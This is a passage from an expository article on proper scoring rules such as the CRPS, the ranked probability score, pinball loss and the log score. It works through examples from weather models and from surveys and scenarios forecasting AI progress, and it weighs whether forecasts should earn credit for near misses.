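where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution. Take a forecast centred on the middle of 2030 with a standard deviation of two years. If the milestone arrives exactly then, the score is 0.47 years, because the forecaster was less certain than hindsight would justify. An error of two years brings it to 1.20, four years to 2.91 and six years to 4.87. By the last step, each additional year of error costs almost one more year of CRPS. The log score for the same forecast falls with the square of the error, so each additional year costs more than the year before.

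### Why the mean has to be finite

The CRPS is proper for any distribution of real numbers, but Gneiting and Raftery establish strict propriety only among distributions with a finite mean. This restriction excludes some forecasts with long tails. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of still waiting after *t* years is 1/*t* for every *t* ≥ 1. That leaves a 10% chance of waiting more than ten years and a 1% chance of more than a century. The average waiting time is infinite because the tail shrinks too slowly.

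The score on any one outcome may still be finite. If the milestone arrives after five years, this forecast has a CRPS of 1.78 years. But its expected CRPS is infinite, as is that of every other forecast the person could submit, so the rule provides no incentive to report the belief accurately. A forecast that gives some probability to "never" has an infinite CRPS once the milestone arrives, unless the evaluator limits the range of dates.

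### How meteorologists came to use the CRPS

Rain forecasts show why meteorologists wanted a score based on cumulative probabilities. A forecast of tomorrow's rainfall usually gives a substantial probability to exactly zero and spreads the rest over positive amounts. The forecast has no ordinary density at zero, so the continuous log score needs special treatment there, whereas the cumulative distribution just has a jump. Meteorologists also wanted a score that gives credit for probability close to the observed value, which Gneiting and Raftery consider particularly desirable when forecasts have several peaks.

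Early users of the continuous ranked probability score had to evaluate its integral numerically, which limited its use at first. Statisticians later derived exact formulas for many common distributions, and free software now provides them. Interest among atmospheric scientists revived around 2000.

By then weather services were relying on ensembles, sets of forecasts produced by running a model many times, for example from slightly different starting conditions. *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014) links the growing importance of the RPS to the use of ensembles. An ensemble is a list of values and has no density, so the log score requires first turning the list into a smooth curve, while the CRPS needs only the distances between the values.

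Suppose three runs predict 14, 16 and 21 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 17 °C. The runs miss by 3, 1 and 4 degrees, an average of 2.67. Averaging the distances over all nine ordered pairs of runs, including each run paired with itself, gives 3.11, and half of that is 1.56. The CRPS is 2.67 minus 1.56, or 1.11 °C.

With so few runs, the three pairs at zero distance make the ensemble look less spread out than the distribution it came from. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe a correction for small ensembles that Ferro and colleagues proposed in 2008. It averages over only the six pairs of different runs and lowers the score here to 0.33 °C. The difference between the corrected and uncorrected scores shrinks as the number of runs grows. The same correction would apply to an AI timeline forecast made up of a few simulated dates.

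Meteorologists often convert the RPS into a skill score, which compares it with the RPS of a reference forecast, as Tippett (2008) explains in *Comment on "The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores"*. The usual reference is climatology, the long-run frequency of each category. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's RPS to the reference's, so a perfect forecast has a skill of 1 and the reference has a skill of 0. AI milestones have no climatology, but a forecast that puts equal probability on each of the five bins can serve as the reference. Its RPS is 0.40 for an outcome in year 3, which gives A a skill of 0.26 and B a skill of −0.06. B does worse than the reference on the RPS but better on the log score, because it gave the correct year a probability of 0.30 rather than 0.20.

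### A comparison of AI and physics-based weather models

Researchers now also use the CRPS to compare AI weather models with models that solve the equations of atmospheric physics. Many of these models produce a single value for each place and time, and researchers have usually compared them by root mean squared error. Critics object that this favours AI models, because developers often train them to minimize squared error.

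In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) convert every model's output into probabilities in the same way. They pair a model's past values with the observed weather and find the forecast distributions that give the lowest average CRPS. The only constraint is that no percentile of the distribution may fall when the model's value rises. The lowest average CRPS is the model's score, which they call the potential CRPS.

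They tested the idea on 10,000 simulated weather outcomes. One invented model reported the underlying weather state, and three others reported the mean, median and 90th percentile of the outcome given that state. All four carried the same information, since anyone could convert one model's values into another's. Their root mean squared errors nevertheless ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, and their mean absolute errors from 5.00 to 9.79. The potential CRPS was 3.52 for all four.

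The researchers then applied the measure to WeatherBench, a series of public datasets for comparing weather models. In the 2020 edition, the physics-based models were clearly ahead. On data from the second edition, the AI model GraphCast outperformed the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' high-resolution physics-based model, which is widely regarded as the leading model of its kind.

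The potential CRPS uses the observed weather to build the distributions it scores, so it can be slightly better than a forecaster could have achieved at the time. But operational forecasts use more sophisticated methods to represent uncertainty. For the European Centre's high-resolution model, these two effects nearly cancelled out, and the potential CRPS was very close to the average CRPS of the Centre's operational ensemble.

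## Scoring surveys and scenarios that give only a few numbers

The CRPS needs a complete distribution, but surveys about AI rarely collect one. Organisers keep questionnaires short by asking for two or three percentiles, or for the probability that a milestone will arrive by each of two or three dates. An evaluator can score those numbers directly, or fit a curve through them and score the curve. Some prominent predictions about AI give only a date, with no probability.

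### Pinball loss and interval scores

Pinball loss scores one percentile at a time. Suppose a forecaster reports the date *q* as the percentile at level *τ* (0.25 for the 25th percentile), and the milestone arrives at *y*. The loss is *τ*(*y* − *q*) if the milestone comes after *q*, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if it comes before. Lower is better. For a 25th percentile, the loss is 0.25 per year if the milestone comes later than the reported date and 0.75 per year if it comes earlier. For the median, the loss is half the absolute error.

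These unequal penalties make the rule proper. If a forecaster moves the reported date one day later, the loss rises by 1 − *τ* of a day if the milestone has already arrived by then, and falls by *τ* of a day if it hasn't. The expected rise and fall are equal when the forecaster's probability of arrival by that date is *τ*.

Suppose a survey asks forecasters A and B only for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the milestone again arrives halfway through year 3, 2.5 years after the start. B's 75th percentile falls in the last bin, and for the table we assume that B expects a milestone in that bin to arrive during year 5.

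| Percentile | A's answer (years from start) | A's loss | B's answer (years from start) | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 1.67 | 0.208 | 0.83 | 0.417 |
| 50th | 2.60 | 0.050 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 75th | 3.50 | 0.250 | 4.17 | 0.417 |
| **Average** | | **0.169** | | **0.278** |

B's median is correct, but A has the lower average loss because A's other two percentiles are closer to the outcome. If B had instead spread the probability in the last bin over ten years, B's 75th percentile would be 5.67 years and the average loss 0.403. A survey that asks for percentiles gets the 75th directly from B, whereas an evaluator working from the bins has to assume it. The three percentiles still don't specify how the last quarter of the probability is distributed, so two forecasters who give the same three percentiles get the same score even if one of them thinks the milestone may take a century.

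The 25th and 75th percentiles also form an interval that should contain the outcome half the time. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − *α*, the interval score is its width plus 2/*α* times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The multiplier is 4 for a 50% interval and 10 for an 80% interval. A's interval is 1.83 years wide and B's is 3.33. Both contain the outcome, so their scores are those widths. If the milestone had arrived at the end of year 4, A would have missed by half a year and scored 3.83, while B would still have scored 3.33. The interval score is 2/*α* times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, so it is proper too.

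The weighted interval score, common in epidemic forecasting, combines several intervals with a median. It multiplies each interval score by *α*/2, adds half the median's absolute error, and divides the total by the number of intervals plus one half. For A this gives (0.25 × 1.833 + 0.5 × 0.1)/1.5 = 0.339, and for B it gives 0.556. Each score is exactly twice the average pinball loss in the table.

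The factor of two puts the score on the same scale as the CRPS, because pinball loss averaged over all percentiles from 0 to 100 is half the CRPS. Each loss can be split into contributions from the dates between *q* and *y*. At a date *t* before the outcome, the percentiles that the forecaster placed at or before *t* contribute. These have levels *τ* from 0 to *F*(*t*), and each contributes *τ*, which integrates to *F*(*t*)²/2. At a date after the outcome, the levels from *F*(*t*) to 1 each contribute 1 − *τ*, which integrates to (1 − *F*(*t*))²/2. Integrating these amounts over all dates gives half of the integral that defines the CRPS.

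With only three percentiles, the weighted interval score only roughly matches the CRPS. A's weighted interval score is 0.339, against a CRPS of 0.315, and B's is 0.556, against 0.454. The three-percentile scores are higher because they leave out the extreme percentiles, where losses are usually small. With all 99 whole percentiles, A's weighted interval score would be 0.318.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

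The first Expert Survey on Progress in AI came out in 2016 from the research group AI Impacts, and its organisers have since repeated it. They asked machine learning researchers about timing in two ways. In the fixed-probability version, respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either version gives three points on a cumulative distribution. To get a full curve for each respondent, the organisers fitted a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and has a long right tail, to the three points. They then averaged the curves.

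Surveys often get different forecasts when they ask for the probability of a milestone within a fixed number of years than when they ask for the date at which it reaches a fixed probability. The two versions would agree if people simply read their answers off a distribution in their heads. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, quotes an example from the survey's organisers. Asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, respondents gave a median of 40 years. Asked for its probability within 40 years, they gave a median of 30%. For an AI that could write a top-forty hit, the median date for a 50% chance was ten years away, but the median probability within ten years was 27.5%. The organisers thought the fixed-years version consistently produced later forecasts. Levermore checked ten of the narrower tasks and found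 later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

At the ten-year mark, a forecast of 50% for the hit song has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the milestone has been reached. A forecast of 27.5% has a squared error of 0.53 if it has been reached and 0.08 if it hasn't. An evaluator who scored only one version would be measuring the effect of the question's wording as well as the experts' knowledge.

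The method used to summarize a survey also affects the date it gives. Levermore gives 2056 as the survey's median for human-level AI, which is the 40-year answer to the fixed-probability question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2061, the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, and reports that the median had moved to 2047 by the 2023 survey. The two summaries of the same survey differ by five years, over a third of the 14-year shift between surveys.

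Nobody can yet score the long-range forecasts, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrow tasks, many of which respondents expected within a few years. Levermore scored the median fixed-probability answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey called a task feasible if a well-resourced laboratory could implement it in less than a year. Levermore therefore took publicly disclosed success by February 2023 as a sign that a task had been feasible a year earlier, and used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, compared with about nine implied by the experts' probabilities.

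The experts' Brier score, here the average squared error of a single probability per task, was 0.19. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Levermore also stretched and compressed the forecasts by a factor of 1.5, making every date later or earlier. These changes gave scores of 0.26 and 0.27, though Levermore's summary and main text disagree about which is which. Assigning the forecasts to the tasks at random gave 0.31 in the one shuffle Levermore tried.

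A tougher comparison is a forecaster who knows that 10 of the 32 tasks will happen, but not which ones, and so gives every task a probability of 31%. That forecaster would score 0.215. The experts did only slightly better. Like the shuffled forecasts, this suggests that they knew something about which tasks would come first.

The stretched forecasts are weaker evidence than they look because Levermore converted dates into probabilities without fitting a curve. If the experts gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore counted the forecast for 5.5 years as 10%. A gamma curve through those two points gives about 24%. Using the curve would lower the forecast's squared error from 0.81 to 0.57 if AI had achieved the task by then, and raise it from 0.01 to 0.06 if it hadn't.

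Rounding down also makes the score jump when forecast dates move. According to Levermore, most of the milestones had a forecast at the five-year mark. Multiplying five years by 1.2 gives six, which is past the cutoff of 5.5, so a task with a 50% chance at five years then counts as 10%. Multiplying all forecast times by 1.2 raised the Brier score to 0.25, while dividing them by 1.2 raised it only to 0.21. Probabilities read from a fitted curve would have changed more gradually.

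Levermore lists the rounding as a caveat and estimates that it and a related simplification added 5–10% to the Brier score. Deciding which milestones had happened also took some judgment, and laboratories may have reached others without announcing them. The sample is small, with only seven tasks forecast at 50–89% and one above 90%. Levermore finds no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over decades, and concludes that the results should move a sceptic only slightly towards the experts' timelines.

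The ten-year horizon, the first in the fixed-years version, passed in 2026, so an evaluator can now score the probabilities given for it without rounding or fitting a curve.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey with much shorter horizons, asking what would happen by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. All questions were optional. Most respondents came through AI Digest's own newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they weren't a cross-section of experts.

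For each quantity, respondents gave a median and could add an 80% interval. Epoch AI compared the answers with the outcomes. The benchmarks cover machine learning research (RE-Bench), software repair (SWE-bench Verified), cybersecurity (Cybench), computer use (OSWorld) and mathematics (FrontierMath). RE-Bench measures performance against a reference solution that scores 1, so results can exceed 1.

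| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
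| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on revenue, which ended the year at nearly twice the forecast. (Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis.) The FrontierMath result somewhat overstates the group's accuracy. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and a score of about 24%, against a previous best of 2%. That score was already above the median year-end forecast of people who answered before the announcement, while those who answered afterwards tended to guess too high. The overall median fell between the two groups' forecasts, almost exactly on the outcome.

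Across all seven questions, 702 of the 906 intervals (77.5%) contained the outcome. That share is consistent with good calibration, but it comes from only seven outcomes. The 111 intervals on the revenue question were all scored against the same surprising outcome, so they provide far less evidence than 111 intervals on separate questions would. Respondents also chose whether to give an interval, and on most questions well under half did.

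Coverage also ignores width, so anyone can cover the outcome by giving an enormous range. The interval score adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing the outcome, and lower scores are better. Suppose one respondent had given $10–25 billion for revenue and another $10–40 billion. With revenue at $30.4 billion, the first interval misses by 5.4 and scores 15 + 10 × 5.4 = 69, while the second scores 30. Had revenue been $16 billion, the median forecast, they would have scored 15 and 30.

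AI Digest also ranked respondents on a leaderboard, where scores ran from about −6 to 2 and higher was better. Neither Epoch AI's analysis nor AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the scoring formula. According to the latter, Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved.

Epoch AI used these scores to test whether people who expected human-level AI soon were better at forecasting the year's progress. On the five benchmarks, those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. The difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.39) and is tiny compared with the range of scores. The first group had forecast faster progress, at least on FrontierMath, but the 2025 results didn't clearly favour either group's forecasts. Even a significant difference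 would have been hard to generalize from, because the test treats respondents as independent although they were all scored on the same five outcomes. It also wouldn't have settled who is right about human-level AI, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far off if they consider benchmarks a poor guide to what AI can do in practice.

The date of a forecast also mattered. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finished 41st of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 who forecast before o3. So that earlier group took only 8 of the top 41 places, about 20%, although it made up a third of the entrants.

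A respondent could also rank highly despite a large miss. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third, although by her own account in Planned Obsolescence she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. Her published revenue forecast for the end of 2026 has a 20th percentile of $60 billion, a median of $110 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. If revenue turns out to be $200 billion, her pinball losses will be 28, 45 and 20, an average of 31. Doubling the average to put it on the same scale as the CRPS gives 62. Her median alone would score 90, so the wide upper range would improve her score.

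### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute built proper scoring into its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from the start. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, 60 "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. The institute uses the Brier score for probabilities of events and pinball loss for forecasts of quantities, which panellists usually give as 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Panellists answer a few questions with a single number, which the institute scores with squared error. This rewards them for giving their mean rather than their median.

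The institute pays prizes for accuracy, and all three rules are proper. But Murphy and colleagues point out that proper rules may not be enough to make honest forecasting the best strategy. If large prizes go only to the top performers, people can improve their chances of winning by giving more extreme forecasts than they believe.

To describe the panel as a whole, the researchers fit a curve to each person's percentiles, much as AI Impacts did. They use a beta distribution for quantities with limits at both ends, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for those with a limit at only one end. They then mix the curves into a single distribution. The choice of curve determines the shape of the tails, because panellists don't say how their probability is spread below the 25th percentile or above the 75th.

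Expert forecasts of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 show how much a summary depends on the method used to combine them. The median forecast was 18%, the median 25th percentile was 9%, and the median 75th percentile was 28%. In the pooled distribution, the 25th and 75th percentiles were 7.3% and 34.6%. The pooled range is wider because it includes disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues separate the two by splitting the pooled variance into the average variance within each person's forecast and the variance between people's means. For this question, the first accounts for 53% of the pooled variance and the second for 47%.

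Such pooling isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. Scoring the pooled curve would therefore test the method of combination along with the experts.

Some questions are also conditional. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, and when that would happen if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80%, with 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065. Those years leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. Multiplying each percentile by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. Scoring 2050 as the panel's unconditional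 median would therefore be a mistake.

There is only early evidence about the panel's accuracy. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. The best score for 2026 can't be lower than that, so the median forecast of 14% will have a pinball loss of at least 9.5 percentage points.

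The spring 2026 survey produced a similar result. It asked about time horizons, here the length of the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that an AI system could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's median and came within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

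Both results suggest that forecasters underestimated progress, and the institute found the same pattern on three other benchmarks in an earlier study. But when a question asks for the best score by a deadline, a new record can show early that a forecast was too low, while nobody can know that a forecast was too high until the deadline. Early results will therefore contain too many underestimates, even if the forecasts as a whole are well calibrated.

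As indirect evidence, Murphy and colleagues also compared past accuracy with current forecasts among members of the public who had taken part in other forecasting studies. More accurate people tended to expect slower progress on some questions, including AI's role in drug discovery, and faster growth on others, including AI investment. All the correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.27, so past accuracy gives little reason to shift the panel's forecasts in either direction.

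### Scenarios without probabilities

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario for AI development through 2027. It gives dates and quantities but no probabilities, so none of the rules for distributions apply to it directly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the publisher's own assessment, instead estimates the pace of progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

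The overall pace on quantitative predictions was about 65%, averaging within categories first. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative about timelines.

The choice noticeably changes the dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen about 32 to 49 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029, which matches the project's own estimate. At 84%, it would happen from about May 2027 to June 2028. The project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for this moves its estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

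A pace also depends on the trajectory used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the project's 2025 timelines model, but 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error.

Ratios have other drawbacks as a measure of accuracy. In the scenario, the leading AI company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure by October, about six months after publication. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a pace of a third, although the prediction was only four months early. The same four-month delay to an event predicted for two years after publication would give a pace of 0.86. Averaging ratios can also mislead. If one prediction comes true at twice the expected pace and another at half, the mean is 1.25, which makes progress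 look ahead of schedule.

Absolute error in months avoids both problems, and it equals the CRPS of a forecast that puts all its probability on one date. Scoring a scenario this way therefore treats its authors as certain of every date, which they may not have been. Suppose a scenario puts an event in mid-2027 and it happens in mid-2029, an error of two years. If the authors had also given an 80% interval covering only 2027, the interval score would be 1 + 10 × 1.5 = 16. An 80% interval from the start of 2026 to the end of 2035 would have scored 10. An evaluator who has only the single date can't tell which of these forecasts the authors had in mind.

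## Should a near miss earn credit?

If the milestone falls in year 3, B does better on the log score and A does better on the ranked probability score (RPS). Which forecast was more accurate depends on whether probability placed on nearby years should earn credit, and statisticians have disagreed about that since around 1970.

### The case for credit

If a milestone arrives in 2026, someone who said 2027 made a more useful forecast than someone who said 2045. If both were certain of their year, the log score scores them equally, because both gave 2026 a probability of zero. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives them errors of 1 year and 19 years.

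Nearness matters for only some questions. Constantinou and Fenton (2012), in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, give the example of a lottery and a temperature forecast. If the winning lottery number is 10, a guess of 9 is as wrong as a guess of 49, but if tomorrow's temperature is 10 degrees, a forecast of 9 is much better than one of 49. Dates and grades of disease are like temperatures in this respect. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) calls sensitivity to distance essential for judging software that grades medical images.

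The losses of people who act on forecasts provide a more exact argument. Suppose many companies must each decide whether to prepare for the milestone arriving by the same deadline. Being caught unprepared costs a company 1, and preparing costs it *c*, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the companies. A company that trusts the forecast prepares if the cumulative probability *F* at the deadline exceeds its *c*. If the milestone arrives in time, the companies with *c* above *F* are unprepared, and each loses 1 − *c* more than it had to. If it doesn't, the companies with *c* below *F* have each wasted *c*. Averaged over the companies, the avoidable loss is (1 − *F*)²/2 in the first case and *F*²/2 in the second.

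The avoidable loss at each deadline is half the squared error that the RPS assigns to it, so the RPS is twice the avoidable loss added up over users with deadlines at each boundary between bins. For an outcome in year 3, these users' avoidable loss totals 0.1475 if they trust A and 0.2125 if they trust B. The argument assumes that every deadline matters equally and that costs are evenly spread, which won't be true of every audience.

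### The case for counting only what happened

Wheatcroft replies that only the outcome was observed. A home win in football shows that a home win was possible, but little or nothing about whether a draw was more likely than an away win. An evaluator therefore has no basis for rewarding one forecaster's probability for the draw over another's.

This argument is less convincing for dates than for football. If researchers reach a milestone in January of year 3, they could probably have reached it a few months earlier or later, so the outcome is some evidence about the neighbouring dates. But forecasters who agree will submit smooth forecasts, and the log score already gives smooth forecasts credit for near misses. If two forecasters submit normal distributions with a standard deviation of two years, one centred a year after the outcome and the other 19 years after it, their log scores are −1.74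 and −46.7. The complaint about 2027 and 2045 therefore applies mainly to forecasts of a single date and to forecasts with gaps or several peaks.

Du cites proofs that the log score is essentially the only smooth, proper rule for continuous outcomes that is local, meaning that it depends solely on the probability density at the outcome. The reason is easiest to see with bins. Suppose the score is some smooth function *f* of the probability given to the correct bin, and a forecaster believes and reports the probabilities *q*. Moving a tiny amount of reported probability from bin *i* to bin *j* changes the expected score in proportion to *qⱼf′*(*qⱼ*) − *qᵢf′*(*qᵢ*). For honest reporting to maximize the expected score, this must be zero for every pair of bins and every belief. With three or more bins, *q f′*(*q*) must then be the same constant for all *q*, so *f*(*q*) must be a multiple of ln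 *q* plus a constant.

An evaluator who wants to encourage honest forecasts and also give credit for near misses must use a score that depends on the probabilities assigned to outcomes that didn't happen. Such a score lacks the log score's direct interpretation as a likelihood ratio.

### Forecasters C and D

Two new forecasters show how much the scoring rules can differ. One of them, C, is a different forecaster from the earlier C, who was certain of year 1. The milestone again arrives in year 3.

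| Bin | C's probability | D's probability | C's squared error at the end of the bin | D's squared error at the end of the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.2304 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2401 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.2401 | 0.4900 |
| Year 4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2304 | 0.4900 |
| Year 5 or later | 0.48 | 0.70 | | |
| **RPS** | | | **0.941** | **0.980** |

C has the better RPS, although C gave year 3 a probability of 2% and D gave it 30%. D has the better log score, −1.204 to −3.912, a likelihood ratio of 15 to 1. A bookmaker who set fair odds from C's probabilities would pay 50 times any stake on year 3, so D would collect 15 on a stake of 0.30. Du makes the general point that a bookmaker should expect to lose money to a gambler whose forecasts have the better log score, even if the bookmaker's forecasts score better on a nonlocal rule.

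C beat D on the RPS because its forecast was more spread out, even though D's was closer to the outcome on average. A date drawn from C's forecast misses by 1.94 bins on average, and one drawn from D's misses by 1.40. The RPS then subtracts a term for the forecast's spread, which is 0.999 for C and 0.420 for D.

Du traces such results to the median. As the outcome moves later, a forecast's CRPS changes at the rate 2*F* − 1, where *F* is the cumulative probability at the outcome. The score therefore falls, which is an improvement, until the outcome reaches the forecast's median, and rises after that. This holds even if the forecast puts little probability near its median. C's median is in year 3, so that outcome gives C its best RPS, while an outcome in either of C's two most probable bins would have given 1.001.

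Du's example uses two forecasts with the same two-peaked shape, one shifted so that its peak falls in the other's gap. In a version of this example using years, one forecaster splits the probability evenly between years 2 and 4, and the other between years 3 and 5. If the milestone arrives halfway through year 3, the forecaster who ruled that year out gets a better CRPS (0.417) than the one who gave it 50% (0.542). Du concludes that every evaluation of probabilistic forecasts should include the log score.

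Sensitivity to distance has a narrower formal definition than the phrase suggests, so these results don't contradict the claim that the RPS has this property. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) defines one forecast as more distant from the outcome than another if its cumulative probability is never lower than the other's before the outcome, never higher from the outcome onwards, and different somewhere. A rule is sensitive to distance if the more distant forecast always gets the worse score.

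In their example, three forecasters each give 0.60 to the middle one of five bins, which then occurs. The first puts 0.20 on each neighbouring bin, the second puts 0.10 on each of the other four, and the third puts 0.20 on each end bin. All three get the same log score. On the scale used here, their RPS is 0.08, 0.10 and 0.16 respectively, rising as the remaining probability is placed farther from the middle bin.

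The definition doesn't rank C against D, because C is further from the outcome at the end of years 1 and 2 and D is further at the end of years 3 and 4. It doesn't rank A against B either, because B's cumulative probability at the end of year 3 is slightly better than A's. Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, who proposed the definition in 1970, acknowledged that it was restrictive. Du notes that the RPS is not sensitive to distance under an alternative definition.

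The deadline argument still explains C's lead. Users with deadlines at the end of year 1 or year 2 did much better with D, who correctly gave the milestone no chance of arriving so early. Those with deadlines at the end of year 3 or year 4 did better with C, who gave it just over 50% while D gave it 30%. C's lead depends on counting the last deadline as much as the others. Without that deadline, D would lead with a total of 0.490 to C's 0.711.

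### Crediting near misses without rewarding exaggeration

An obvious way to credit near misses is to count the probability placed near the outcome as well as on it. FluSight, an influenza forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, did this until its 2018/19 season, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recounts. The organizers wanted to measure "accuracy of practical significance", so they scored each forecast by the logarithm of the total probability it gave to the correct bin and its neighbours. For forecasts of the week in which the season peaked, the neighbours were the weeks immediately before and after.

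The widened score is improper. It amounts to blurring the forecast and then taking the ordinary log score, so forecasters do best by submitting a sharper forecast than they believe, which the blurring then spreads out again. Suppose FluSight's rule applied to the AI milestone, with one year counted on either side. A expects a score of −0.467 from an honest forecast, but can raise this to −0.368 by reporting 0.14 for year 2, 0.61 for year 3 and 0.25 for year 4, even though A believes year 3 has a 25% chance.

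The incentive is large enough to matter in practice. In *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, Bracher (2019) took a Los Alamos team's national flu forecasts for the 2016/17 season and rewrote each one to maximize its expected score, treating the original as the team's true belief. The average score improved on all seven quantities in the contest. For illness levels one week ahead, it rose from −0.30 to −0.19, even though the rewritten forecasts had gaps between spikes and would have been little use to health officials. Bracher doubts that anyone gamed the contest deliberately, but a team that tunes its model to the contest's score could exaggerate without noticing. FluSight switched to the ordinary log score for 2019/20, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*.

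The RPS is one of several proper alternatives. Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), in *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, construct families of rules that are strictly proper and sensitive to distance. With these rules, evaluators can also measure a forecast's value relative to a baseline they choose, whereas standard rules have a default baseline built in.

One simple rule with both properties uses the RPS's yes-or-no questions but replaces the squared error with a logarithm. It adds up the log of the probability given to the correct answer at each boundary. For an outcome in year 3, the three rules compare as follows.

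| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −1.386 | −1.204 | −3.912 | −1.204 |
| RPS (lower is better) | 0.295 | 0.425 | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| Sum of log scores at the boundaries (higher is better) | −1.098 | −1.575 | −2.654 | −2.408 |

The last rule puts A ahead of B, as the RPS does, and D ahead of C, as the log score does. Crediting near misses therefore doesn't require ranking C above D. The RPS does so because it squares the errors. An evaluator can compare the forecasts with a baseline of equal probabilities by subtracting the baseline's score of −1.468. A then scores 0.370, and the other three score below zero. The rule still gives minus infinity to a forecaster who was certain of the wrong answer at any boundary. D would have received that score if the milestone had arrived in year 1.

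Evaluators can also choose what counts as near by changing how the RPS formula measures the distance between bins. If all bins are at distance 1 from each other, the formula gives half the Brier score. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) extends the formula to networks, where the task might be to identify the person who started an epidemic. The rule stays strictly proper only if the distance meets a mathematical condition. Researchers working on such tasks often score only the distance between the most likely candidate and the true one, a method that Hilfiker and colleagues show is improper.

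### A test on football matches

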